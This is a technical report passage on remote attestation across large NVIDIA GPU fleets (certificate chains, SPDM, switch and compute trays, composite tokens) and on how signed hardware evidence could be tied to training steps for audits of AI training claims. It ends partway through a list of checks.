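# Hardware attestation across large GPU fleets, and how it can be tied to the steps of a training run

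## Attestation and training steps: the background

Remote attestation lets a distant party check facts about a computer. A component inside the computer holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement identifying the device and the firmware or software it has loaded. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A network operator might use attestation to keep altered computers off the network, and a hospital might use it to decide which systems may receive patient records. NVIDIA offers it for its data-centre GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, and advertises it for anything from one GPU to a global fleet.

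Suppose an operator, the party that runs a cluster of GPUs, claims that certain machines trained a certain model. A signed statement about firmware cannot verify this claim, because a GPU with correct firmware multiplies whatever matrices it receives, whether or not they belong to the declared model. To check it, an outsider needs signed evidence about the hardware, a record of what the training did at each step, and a way to show that this hardware produced that record. Vendors ship much of the hardware evidence, and researchers have tested step-by-step records on small models, but no publicly described system joins the two across a frontier training run.

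Governments are already involved in disputes of this kind. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official claimed that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, possibly in violation of US export controls. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the US government expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of the chips. The official declined to tell Reuters how the government got its information. Outsiders had no way to check the accusation or a denial of it.

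The idea of using hardware to check AI developers' claims predates the current chips. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) recommended that industry and academia develop security features for AI accelerators so that outsiders could verify those claims.

### From challenge to verdict

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, has a common vocabulary for attestation called RATS. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines each role by what it produces and consumes. The attester, which is the device, produces evidence. The verifier compares the evidence with a policy and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to decide, for instance, whether to believe an operator. The manufacturer usually fills two more roles. As endorser, it vouches for the device's ability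 to measure and sign securely, and as reference value provider, it publishes the measurements that acceptable firmware should produce.

At the factory, a GPU receives or internally generates a pair of keys. The private key stays in the chip and produces signatures, which are short strings that only the holder of that key can compute for a given message. Anyone can check these signatures with the public key. The manufacturer signs the device's public key to make a certificate. In practice, the manufacturer's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs the next, and so on down to the device's key. The verifier follows this certificate chain back up to a root that it already trusts.

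When the GPU starts, code that nobody can change measures the first firmware before running it, and that firmware measures whatever loads next. Measuring a file means computing its hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 32 bytes. Changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same hash. Each layer measures the next because altered firmware, if it were the only code measuring itself, could report a false hash.

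The verifier then challenges the device by sending a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The device signs the nonce together with its measurements and settings and returns this evidence with its certificates. The verifier checks that the certificate chain ends in a trusted root, that the manufacturer has not revoked any certificate in it, that the signature covers the right nonce, and that the measurements match the reference values. Its verdict may be a pass or fail, or a list of findings. Someone then has to act on it. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, points out that attestation has no effect on security if the results go into a log that nobody reads.

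NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service acts as verifier, its Reference Integrity Manifest service supplies reference values, and its OCSP service reports revoked certificates. This is convenient, but it makes NVIDIA the endorser, reference value provider and verifier. A customer will probably accept this, but a government checking a rival's data centre might want to run its own verifier. The RATS architecture allows that, though the government would still depend on NVIDIA's root key.

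Who sees the evidence also varies. Birkholz and colleagues describe two models. In the passport model, the device gets a signed result from the verifier and presents it to the relying party. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence itself and forwards it to a verifier it trusts. Operators have reason to prefer the passport model, since raw evidence can expose firmware versions that help an attacker, while a suspicious auditor has reason to prefer the background check because it lets the auditor choose the verifier.

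The nonce shows that the device signed after the challenge, but not when it took the measurements, which may date from its last boot. The device's state can also change a moment after it signs. For a training run that lasts weeks, this is arguably the most consequential limit of the procedure, because the evidence describes only moments, while the operator's claim also covers the time between them. A pass also doesn't show that the device is the right one. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that would admit to its network only the healthy laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. A healthy GPU in another building would pass a challenge just as easily, so an auditor needs a roster of the particular devices that take part in the run.

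To extend the evidence from firmware to the training program, an operator can run the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose code the processor measures and whose memory the host operating system cannot read or change. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes how a remote party can then check the hash of a specific program inside a genuine TEE before trusting its output. In data centres the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how NVIDIA extends the same boundary to its accelerators: the hardware encrypts the link between CPU and GPU and the traffic between GPUs, and the remote party checks a signed quote from the Intel processor and a report from the GPU. Researchers have broken TEEs, and attacks are easier for anyone who possesses the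 machine.

### One training step on a cluster

Training repeats one operation many thousands of times. A model is a large set of numbers, its weights. At each step the program runs the model on a batch of text, computes how far its predictions were off, and works out a gradient for every weight: how much, and in which direction, a small change in that weight would alter the error. An optimizer then adjusts the weights, using the gradients and some running averages that it keeps from earlier steps. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, a proposal for certifying what data went into a model, write the operation as a function:

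$(\theta_{i+1}, s_{i+1}) = f(\theta_i, s_i, d_i)$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for the weights before the step, $s_i$ for the optimizer's state and $d_i$ for the batch. A record of the step must specify every term in that line, including the code, $f$.

If one GPU did everything, it could hash each term and sign the lot. On a large cluster no GPU has everything. Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, trained an internal NVIDIA model with two trillion parameters on 12,288 GB300 GPUs. At two bytes per parameter the weights alone take up 4 terabytes, while one of these GPUs has about 0.3 terabytes of memory. So the software divides the work, and it does so along several lines at once:

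- **Data parallelism** gives different GPUs different text. In the largest run each GPU processed a single sequence of 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), out of a batch of about 100 million.
- **Sharding** splits the stored weights. Each GPU kept 1/64 of every large matrix outside the model's expert blocks. It collected the missing pieces from other GPUs just before a multiplication and freed the memory afterwards.
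- **Expert parallelism** applies to models in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, the experts. Different GPUs hold different experts and send tokens back and forth.
- **Tensor parallelism** has several GPUs each compute a slice of the same multiplication.
- **Pipeline parallelism** puts different layers of the model on different GPUs, which pass intermediate results along.

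Developers combine types of parallelism to suit their hardware. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on NVIDIA's older H200 GPUs that used 16 pipeline stages and eight-way expert parallelism, with no tensor parallelism. Each step processed roughly 64 million tokens, later increased to 75 million.

Once per step, the GPUs must combine their gradients, because each has computed them only from its own text. In the large run of Fan and colleagues, the optimizer needs a whole matrix to compute an update, so the software assigns each matrix to one group of GPUs, which computes the new values and sends them to all the other groups. Most GPUs therefore continue with weights that they did not update themselves, and a fault or a deliberate change in one group would reach the rest at the next step. In one configuration that Fan and colleagues describe, the switches that connect the GPUs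 also add up gradients in transit, so a roster that listed only GPUs would omit some of the chips that do arithmetic.

The operator periodically saves the weights and the optimizer's state to storage. This checkpoint lets the run resume after a crash. It is also split into pieces, and the software of Fan and colleagues records each piece's position in the full matrix so that a different number of GPUs can load it later. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes how data moves through a smaller production cluster of 504 B200 GPUs. The eight GPUs in each server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast GPU-to-GPU link, while training data and checkpoints travel over a separate network to shared storage. The operator kept three of the 63 servers as spares, so the machines used in a run can change when one fails.

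An uncompromised GPU could therefore sign only for its own part of the step, which covers some sequences, some shards, and some numbers received over a network from devices it has no information about. Anyone who wants evidence about the whole step has to combine what the individual GPUs signed.

### An example cluster

A hypothetical cluster of 1,024 racks illustrates the size of that job. It trains one model for 60 days at 20 seconds per step, or 259,200 steps. Each rack is NVIDIA's GB200 design with 72 GPUs. The rack contents below come from NVIDIA's *Hardware* page, and the cluster totals are those figures multiplied by 1,024.

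| Component | Per rack | Example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 73,728 |
| CPUs | 36 | 36,864 |
| Compute trays (4 GPUs, 2 CPUs each) | 18 | 18,432 |
| NVLink switch trays (2 switch chips each) | 9 | 9,216 |
| Network cards for the cluster network | 72 | 73,728 |
| Data processing units for storage and management | 36 | 36,864 |

The cluster has exactly six times as many GPUs as Fan and colleagues' largest run. The step time of twenty seconds is a round figure. Fan and colleagues' steps took about six seconds, estimated from their reported throughput and the usual six operations per active parameter per token.

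Suppose each GPU has signed one piece of evidence. The operator can commit to all 73,728 pieces with a Merkle tree. It hashes each piece, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. Publishing the root fixes the whole collection, since a change to any piece would change the root. To prove later that one GPU's evidence was included, the operator gives an auditor that evidence and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. For this cluster that means 17 hashes, or 544 bytes, and the auditor sees none of the other GPUs' evidence.

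The same trick works on the shards of a checkpoint or on the steps of a run, and there it saves even more. Keeping the full weights of a two-trillion-parameter model after every step would fill about a million terabytes. One 32-byte hash per step comes to 8.3 megabytes for the entire run. (A hash alone reveals nothing about whether the weights are the right ones, of course. It only stops the operator from swapping them afterwards.)

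If every GPU answered a new challenge at every step, the run would produce about 19 billion signed pieces of evidence. Any practical scheme will have to rely on one round of evidence for many steps and accept some risk about what happens between rounds.

### Who would ask for the record

How much risk is acceptable depends on whom the auditor suspects, and of what.

A customer who buys training time may suspect the provider of cutting corners. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) write that a tenant has to trust that the accelerator remains the same physical machine over time, belongs to the hardware class on the bill, and runs at the advertised site. They add that many rented accelerators give ordinary tenants no access to vendor attestation. The provider has physical possession of the machines, but its motive is money, so evidence that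 costs more to forge than the fraud would earn may well be enough.

A developer may want the record for its own protection. It knows what it meant to train but worries that an intruder, an insider or a supplier of counterfeit parts interfered. Trusted Computing Group warns that a single bad software push can make a whole fleet unsafe, even if the hardware is genuine. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, suggest that proof of the training process could also help detect accidental or malicious corruption when many workers train a model together. The developer has a large advantage over every other kind of auditor because it can inspect its own code, data and weights.

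A regulator worries that the developer itself may make a false declaration, for example about a run that used more compute than reported or skipped a promised safety test. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines a proposal to build a secure checking processor into AI hardware, lists the facts that an outsider might want to confirm: the amounts of compute and data, the number of parameters, and which evaluations the developer ran, when, and with what results. It also describes the hope of proving that a run met the requirements without disclosing the exact figures. This matters commercially because the developer will want to keep its methods secret from the regulator's staff as well as from competitors.

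States that are party to an agreement have the strongest suspicions, and the opponent they suspect has a state's resources. The literature on this case calls the monitored operator the prover and the inspecting side the verifier, though RATS uses "verifier" differently. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes a prover that controls the machines' workload, number formats, clock speeds and idle states, and that may wish to run undeclared computation. The attestation that cloud companies sell was not built for such an opponent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a substantial but narrowing gap between commercial attestation and a version that would resist a state with physical access.

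Even with better chips, states would still have difficulty confirming that certain things did not happen, which is much of what they want to know. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets a separate goal of establishing that no large use of AI compute goes undeclared, for example because the prover has quietly deleted or hidden some of its certificates. A signed record covers only the machines that signed it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that distributed training makes this problem worse, because sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. The example cluster would divide into about fifteen such sites.

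## What a single chassis can attest

An auditor's evidence starts with a report signed by a single device. NVIDIA documents how to check a report from its GPUs but has published little about how the GPUs produce it. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed that process for the H100. They modified the open-source parts of the driver to log its exchanges with the chip, then compared the logs with NVIDIA's patents. Some steps inside the chip remain guesswork.

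### The fused key and the boot sequence

When NVIDIA makes a GPU, it burns a secret unique to that chip, called the device identity key, into a set of fuses. Nobody can rewrite the key, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read it.

The GPU signs its reports with a second key pair, the attestation key, which is separate from the identity key. It derives this pair from the fused secret and measurements of certain firmware, so a change to that firmware produces a different attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for the new public key. The verifier also compares a firmware identifier in the certificate with the one in the report, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the findings that the verifier issues.

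Several processors start in turn. On some boards, a separate Microchip controller checks the firmware of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor (FSP), and read-only code in the FSP checks it again. The FSP then checks the first firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the chip, and that firmware checks the larger program the GSP will run. A processor called SEC2 starts last, but Gu and colleagues could not observe that step because it happens entirely inside the chip.

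Much of this firmware comes from outside the GPU. The driver package contains the GSP's firmware, and the driver passes it to the GPU at startup. A hostile host could substitute a file without NVIDIA's signature, but the FSP would reject it. An old version with a known security hole is harder to catch because NVIDIA signed it, but the measurements help by recording which version the GPU loaded.

### The SPDM exchange

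The request for measurements uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for questioning a component about its identity and firmware. One side, the requester, sends commands, and the device responds. NVIDIA (2025) lists the commands that its networking devices support, and they show how an exchange runs:

1. GET_VERSION, GET_CAPABILITIES and NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS settle the protocol version, the functions available and the cryptography. These devices use SHA-384, which produces 48-byte hashes, and signatures on the P-384 elliptic curve.
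2. GET_DIGESTS returns hashes of the device's certificate chains. A requester that already has the right chain on file can stop there. Otherwise GET_CERTIFICATE fetches it.
3. CHALLENGE has the device sign a nonce, which proves that it holds the private key.
4. GET_MEASUREMENTS sends a nonce and returns the measurements, with a signature if the requester wants one.

For a GPU, the requester is NVIDIA's kernel driver and the responder runs on the GSP. A remote auditor communicates with the GPU only through software on the server. This software passes the auditor's nonce to the driver, and the signed report comes back the same way.

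### What the GPU signs

The H100's report has few parts, and the caller controls only one of them.

| Part of the report | Content | Can the caller choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | 32 bytes | Yes |
| Measurement records | 64 records, each with a measurement specification, a size and a hash of a component such as firmware or configuration | No |
| Opaque block | Identifiers for the driver and VBIOS versions | No |
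| Signature | Made with the attestation key | No |

The VBIOS is the firmware stored in flash memory on the GPU board. If the GPU uses 48-byte hashes, as NVIDIA's networking devices do, the 64 hashes take up 3,072 bytes, and the signature adds 96. The certificates come on top of that. One round of hashes from all the GPUs in the example cluster would then amount to about 226 megabytes, which is nothing for such a network. (This is a calculation from the format, not a measured size.)

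"Driver version" is a misleading label for what the GPU measures. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that attestation still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified kernel driver. According to the reply, the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loaded onto it. The kernel driver runs on the CPU, and GPU attestation does not check it directly. To detect an altered driver, an auditor needs evidence from the CPU about the virtual machine in which the driver runs.

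The verifier produces a longer list of claims from the report, with 31 per GPU in the current version of NVIDIA's list. They include a unique identifier, the hardware model, the firmware versions, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging is off, and the result of each signature and certificate check. An optional claim lists the GPU's links to NVLink switches, which helps to check a rack's wiring. None of the 31 describes the program the GPU is running, the contents of its memory or the amount of work it has done.

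A caller who wants the GPU to sign something about a training run therefore has to use the nonce. Suppose an auditor sends a random challenge $c$ and the operator has a step record with the hash $r$. The operator can request a report with the nonce

$n = \text{SHA-256}(c \,\|\, r)$

where $\|$ means joining the two strings. The result is 32 bytes long, so it fits. The auditor later receives $r$, recomputes $n$ and compares it with the nonce in the report. A match shows that somebody with access to the GPU's driver knew $r$ after the auditor issued $c$. It does not show that the GPU took part in the step, because the GPU will sign any 32 bytes that it receives.

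### Certificates, revocation and reference values

Five certificates link the report to NVIDIA. The GPU supplies the attestation and device identity certificates, and the driver supplies those for the provisioning authority, the GPU model and the root. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier discards that certificate and uses its own copy. It checks the signatures from the device identity certificate upward and queries NVIDIA's OCSP service to see whether any certificate has been revoked. The service signs its responses and includes the verifier's nonce in them, so nobody can replay an old response after a revocation.

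In a sample result published by Intel (2026), the GPU's certificate chain expires on the last day of the year 9999, so NVIDIA would have to revoke a certificate to withdraw trust from a compromised chip. The certificates behind the reference values in the same sample expire sooner, in October and December 2027. An auditor who may want to re-examine evidence years later should keep the reference files and the revocation responses along with the reports.

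To find the right reference values, the verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the opaque block and downloads a file for each from NVIDIA's Reference Integrity Manifest service. It checks the signatures on both files, combines their values and compares them with the GPU's measurements. The files label their entries by number, so an outsider may see that a measurement differs without knowing which component it covers.

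A GPU's measurements can fail to match the reference values even when nobody has tampered with it. Diagnostics on some Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) permanently disable faulty memory channels by programming fuses, which changes the measurements. Drivers older than r550.127.05 do not recognise the change, so a properly repaired GPU fails attestation. NVIDIA tells customers that such failures are not a security vulnerability. An operator could give the same explanation for a GPU that had been tampered with, but an auditor would be able to distinguish the two cases by repeating the test with a newer driver.

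Attestation time depends partly on services outside the data centre. Intel warns that if NVIDIA's verification service responds slowly, the nonce may expire before the request is complete, and it advises clients to retry. An operator deciding how often to run checks would have to time the whole exchange, including remote calls, because the signing time alone would underestimate the total.

### Confidential mode and its price

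NVIDIA's *Attestation*, the instructions for its client tools, lists a confidential virtual machine as a prerequisite for GPU attestation. An operator who follows these instructions to get a signed report must also accept the restrictions of confidential computing.

In this mode the virtual machine and the GPU exchange encrypted data through a staging buffer outside their protected memory. The encryption keys come from the same SPDM session. On an H100, the two sides derive 44 keys from one shared secret, and 32 of them are for the engines that copy data.

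In confidential mode, the GPU also hides most of its control registers from the host. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the H100's entire 16-megabyte register space from the host. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, only 0.02% did, or 1,042 fields. They found no public documentation explaining each of these fields, and they ask NVIDIA to say why the host still needs them.

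In full confidential mode, the GPU accepts no work until a ready flag is set. The attestation software usually sets it after a successful check. This is a good safeguard for a customer who distrusts the cloud provider. But users can also set the flag by hand, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), so the flag gives no protection against an operator who is the user and wants to skip the check.

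This mode was poorly suited to large training runs in August 2025, the date of those notes. A confidential virtual machine could have only one GPU, whether Hopper or the newer Blackwell. Another mode, Protected PCIe, gave a virtual machine eight Hopper GPUs and four NVSwitches but left the traffic between the GPUs unencrypted. Both modes excluded GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the CPU's memory. Clusters commonly use it to exchange gradients between servers. Long runs were also a problem under Protected PCIe because its encryption uses a counter that must never repeat. Transfers fail once the counter runs out, and the only way to get fresh keys was to restart the virtual machine.

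At least some machines no longer have the one-GPU limit. Intel's June 2026 documentation lists simultaneous attestation of several B200s, which are Blackwell GPUs. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user reports that eight-GPU B200 systems work with the 590 series of drivers. According to the thread, Blackwell also has dedicated hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at nearly full speed. A training cluster still has far more GPUs than one of these eight-GPU servers.

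### The GB200 switch tray

Besides its GPUs, a chassis holds many chips that run their own firmware, and someone who controlled one of them could interfere with training even if every GPU passed attestation. NVIDIA documents attestation in detail for the switch tray of a GB200 rack, for example. The tray contains no GPUs but carries the NVLink traffic between them, and six of its components sign evidence.

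| Signer | What it measures | Ways to collect the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust for the management controller | The controller's firmware image | Redfish or NVUE |
| Root of trust for the FPGA | The FPGA's configuration | Redfish or NVUE |
| Root of trust for the CPU firmware | The UEFI boot firmware | Redfish or NVUE |
| Root of trust for NVSwitch 0 | The switch chip's firmware | Redfish or NVUE |
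| Root of trust for NVSwitch 1 | The switch chip's firmware | Redfish or NVUE |
| Trusted Platform Module (TPM) on the CPU module | Boot loaders and UEFI settings | NVUE only |

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer separate from the tray's main CPU. It has its own network port, so administrators can manage the tray even when the operating system is down. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the manufacturer can reconfigure. Each of the first five signers is an external root of trust, a separate chip that protects another component's firmware. Two flash memories each hold a copy of that firmware, and the root of trust reports on both copies and on its own firmware.

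An auditor can request measurements through Redfish, an industry standard for managing servers over the web. The auditor's software logs in to the BMC and requests a list of components, which includes the five external roots of trust. For each one, it fetches NVIDIA's certificate chain from slot 0. It then posts a request with a nonce, the slot number and the value 0xFF, which selects all measurements. The BMC returns the address of a task and collects the measurements over SPDM in the background. The software queries that address until the task is complete, then downloads the signed result. Once again, the nonce is the only parameter that can hold arbitrary data from the caller.

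The second way to request evidence is through NVUE, the management interface of NVOS, which NVIDIA describes as the Linux-based operating system of its switch trays. The nonce is optional in NVUE, and the BMC generates one if the caller omits it. A BMC-generated nonce is adequate for an administrator's routine check, but a remote auditor should refuse evidence that relies on one, because the operator could have collected it at any time.

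The TPM is a standard security chip that records how a computer booted. It has a set of registers called PCRs, which software cannot overwrite at will. Software can only extend them:

$\text{PCR}_{\text{new}} = H(\text{PCR}_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$

where $H$ is the hash function and $m$ is the newest measurement. The final value depends on every measurement and on their order. On request, the TPM signs the registers together with a nonce, and this signed statement is known as a quote. The BMC cannot supply it. The auditor has to go through the switch's own operating system, on different network ports, so a full check of the tray requires two logins and two procedures.

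Reference values exist for only part of what the tray reports. NVIDIA (2025) lists eight PCRs in the quote but supplies reference values for only two, PCR 0 (core boot firmware) and PCR 7 (secure-boot policy). PCR 4, which covers the boot loaders, has none. An operator could obtain the missing values by booting a tray with known software and recording the result. An outside auditor would have to witness or repeat this process.

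For the external roots of trust, NVIDIA publishes signed files of reference values in CoRIM format, one for each of the tray's three update packages. The BMC package always includes an FPGA image, so a tray with only one of the two updated may fail attestation. The reference values also match only when both flash copies of a component's firmware are identical and both NVSwitches run the same version. These conditions don't hold for a short time during an update, and an auditor who challenges a tray then will see a mismatch.

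The files leave out anything specific to one device, such as serial numbers, and NVIDIA instructs verifiers to ignore measurements that have no reference value. This instruction makes sense for checking whether the firmware is genuine, but a verifier that followed it would accept a tray whose components had all been swapped for others of the same model. To maintain a roster of devices, the auditor has to compare the signed serial numbers with its own list.

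### The compute tray

Each GB200 compute tray has four GPUs, two CPUs, four network cards and two data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors. An auditor who held the compute tray to the same standard as the switch tray would want evidence from all twelve devices and from the tray's BMC.

The network parts work much like the switch tray. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 network cards and the BlueField-3 DPU among the devices that attest over SPDM 1.1. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* shows what some of the records contain. A ConnectX-8 card reports the 48-byte hashes of two layers of its firmware, each of which should match a value in one of the card's certificates. A nine-byte record identifies the card's vendor and type. The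 card also reports its firmware's minimum security version, a number manufacturers use to keep a device from returning to a version with known flaws.

Gradients and, in many clusters, training data pass through these cards, and a card with altered firmware might change either one. Evidence about the card's firmware makes this less likely but provides no information about the data that passed through.

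Confidential mode on the GPU works only with a CPU that can run confidential virtual machines. Gu and colleagues name Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV as the technologies for this. The CPUs in a GB200 tray are NVIDIA's Arm-based Grace chips, which have neither. Before relying on the published procedure for GPUs, the operator of the example cluster would have to find out from NVIDIA how it applies to this tray and what evidence the Grace CPU can add.

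### Host software or management controller

An auditor's request can reach a device through the server's operating system and driver, or through the BMC. An intermediary on either path can drop the request, delay it or falsely report that the device is broken. Without the device's key, it cannot change a measurement and still produce a valid signature. It could, however, forward the nonce to a genuine device elsewhere. The auditor can detect this by checking the roster, unless the operator has put a listed device in the wrong place.

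When software on the host collects the evidence, whoever administers the host controls the path the evidence takes. In a confidential virtual machine, the CPU protects the driver, and the CPU's own evidence should reveal a modified driver if the measurements cover the whole image. Without that protection, the operator can replace the driver.

The BMC path bypasses the host's operating system, so a tenant or intruder who controls only that system has less opportunity to interfere. The operator still has full control. It holds the BMC's password, and an outside verifier cannot see the BMC gather evidence from the other components. The BMC's own root of trust measures the firmware that does the gathering, which gives the auditor some reassurance. However, Gu and colleagues count the BMC among the interfaces an attacker could use to change a GPU's settings. An auditor may do best to collect evidence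 by both paths where the hardware allows it and investigate any disagreement.

Neither path should slow training much. A BMC has its own processor and network port. A request through the driver occupies the GSP, but the GSP handles management while other parts of the GPU do the arithmetic. Still, the GPUs in a large run wait for one another at every step, so a pause in one delays the rest. An operator would want to measure the effect before scheduling challenges in the middle of a run, or send them during pauses that happen anyway, such as a restart after a failure. Turning on confidential mode is more disruptive because it requires a GPU reset, so the operator has to do it before training starts.

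### One result for CPU and GPU

Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, can give an auditor a single answer covering a CPU and up to eight GPUs per request. Client software collects a signed quote from the Intel processor about the confidential virtual machine, along with a report from each GPU, and sends them to Intel. Intel verifies the quote itself and forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed result. Intel then checks NVIDIA's certificate, includes NVIDIA's result in its own, and signs the combined result as a token.

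In Intel's sample token, the GPU part has an overall verdict and separate details for each GPU, all with the same nonce. The processor's part contains measurements of the virtual machine and a field for runtime data, which in the sample holds a nonce and a public key. The GPU entries have no such field. A program inside the virtual machine could create a key pair, put the public key in the runtime data field and sign statements about the training with the private key. The processor's quote would then connect those statements to a measured virtual machine, which the GPU's report alone cannot do.

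A signed token can still report problems. The sample gives every GPU a clean result but marks the processor's security version as out of date and lists six advisories that apply to it. Another of Intel's examples shows one GPU that passes and one whose measurements do not match. The party relying on the token therefore has to write a policy that states which findings it will tolerate. A policy that checked only the overall GPU verdict would accept the first sample despite the outdated security version. The sample token expires 300 seconds after Intel issues it, which is equivalent to 15 steps of the example run.

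The token contains both sets of claims, but nothing in the sample proves that the GPUs are attached to that processor. Intel's documentation allows for a GPU on a remote server. The software in the virtual machine has to establish the connection, by exchanging keys with a GPU and using only that GPU afterwards. An auditor can rely on this to the extent that it has examined the software and found its hash among the processor's measurements.

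Combining the evidence also adds a dependency, because Intel issues no token if NVIDIA's service is unavailable. Intel offers a local verifier that avoids calling NVIDIA's verification service each time, but it still gets its reference values and revocation answers from NVIDIA. The example cluster could not use the composite token, because its Grace CPUs cannot produce an Intel quote.

### Accelerators from other companies

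According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA was the first to sell a GPU with confidential computing. Earlier research had proposed similar designs, including Graviton, which changed the GPU's command processor. Graviton's designers could evaluate it only by emulation because they could not alter NVIDIA's hardware. Researchers have also built confidential computing for other kinds of AI accelerator, which they could generally customise more freely.

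The large cloud companies also take part in NVIDIA's system. Google Cloud has a verification interface that accepts evidence from NVIDIA GPUs and NVSwitches. Each request must contain one of three types of evidence: single GPU, Protected PCIe, or several GPUs in secure mode. The interface covers the NVIDIA hardware that Google rents out but not Google's own accelerators, the TPUs. Similarly, AMD supplies CPUs for NVIDIA's confidential computing, but an auditor can't learn anything about AMD's GPUs from that.

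An auditor of a cluster built from AMD GPUs, Google TPUs or AWS's Trainium chips would need to ask those companies the same questions: whether each accelerator holds its own key or relies on a security chip on the server to attest for it, whether an outsider can obtain the raw evidence and the reference values, and whether there is a signed field for data that the caller chooses. SPDM is an open standard, so some of the software for collecting evidence might carry over, but the certificates and reference values would not.

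Google and AWS present a further difficulty because they design their accelerators and also run the data centres that house them. With NVIDIA hardware, the company that vouches for the chip is usually not the operator under inspection. If Google made a claim about a training run on its own TPUs, the auditor would rely on Google for the chip's identity, the list of acceptable firmware and the claim itself. A foreign government would probably want to examine the chips or their firmware independently.

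## Attesting racks and network topology

Suppose an auditor of the example cluster has collected reports from all 73,728 GPUs. Every signature is valid, every nonce is correct and no identifier appears twice. The reports prove that 73,728 genuine GPUs exist, run approved firmware and were switched on and able to receive the auditor's request, but not that they form one machine. Some could be in another city, and others could be idle. NVIDIA's published list of claims for its GPUs has no field for the GPU's rack or chassis.

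A dishonest operator could exploit this gap by relay or by substitution. In a relay, the auditor challenges one machine and a different machine answers. For example, software on a tray of GPUs with altered firmware could forward the nonce to a healthy tray in another building and return that tray's signed reports as its own. In a substitution, the operator swaps one device for another, perhaps by replacing a GPU after it has passed attestation. Neither trick requires a forged signature, so checking each report more carefully won't expose it.

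### How to tie devices together

The auditor can send the same nonce to every device at once, so that all the evidence is produced after the same moment. But this does little against a relay, because a nonce can be forwarded to another building almost as easily as to the next tray.

Encrypted sessions between devices give more protection because they tie a device's identity to the data it exchanges. Two GPUs each generate a temporary key pair and exchange the public halves. Each signs both halves with its certified key and checks the other's signature. They then derive a secret that nobody else can compute and use it to encrypt and authenticate what they send. An intermediary can still carry the traffic, but it can't read it or change it undetected. A relay between buildings would also need enough bandwidth to carry all of the traffic. According to VentureBeat, each GPU in a GB300 rack has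 an NVLink bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second. Without a connection of that order, the GPUs would spend much of their time waiting. This protection depends on the firmware sending training data only within the session.

A device can also sign a list of its neighbours, the devices it is directly linked to. If a GPU and a switch list each other in their reports, forwarding the nonce to a GPU elsewhere no longer works, because that GPU has different neighbours.

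Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have proposed a result format that reports this binding separately from the health of each device. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) covers an Intel confidential virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each component gets its own verdict, and an optional field records whether all of them are provably bound to each other. The field can be true, false or unknown, and a suspicious auditor should treat "unknown" as a failure.

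The format, an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF, would be a poor fit for a large training run. It assumes that the set of GPUs stays fixed after setup and that GPUs don't share confidential data with one another over links such as NVLink. But in a long run, the operator replaces machines that fail, and the GPUs exchange gradients at every step.

### Eight GPUs and four switches

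NVIDIA already ships a check of the connections inside one server. It belongs to Protected PCIe, the mode that places eight H100 or H200 GPUs and four NVSwitches in a single confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Architecture* gives the order of the checks, which condenses to five stages:

1. The tool counts the GPUs and switches and confirms that each is set up for confidential computing.
2. It collects evidence from the GPUs and passes it to a local or remote verifier.
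3. If the GPUs pass, it collects and checks evidence from the switches.
4. If the switches pass, it checks the topology.
5. It works out the overall result, sets the GPUs' ready state and displays the outcome of each check.

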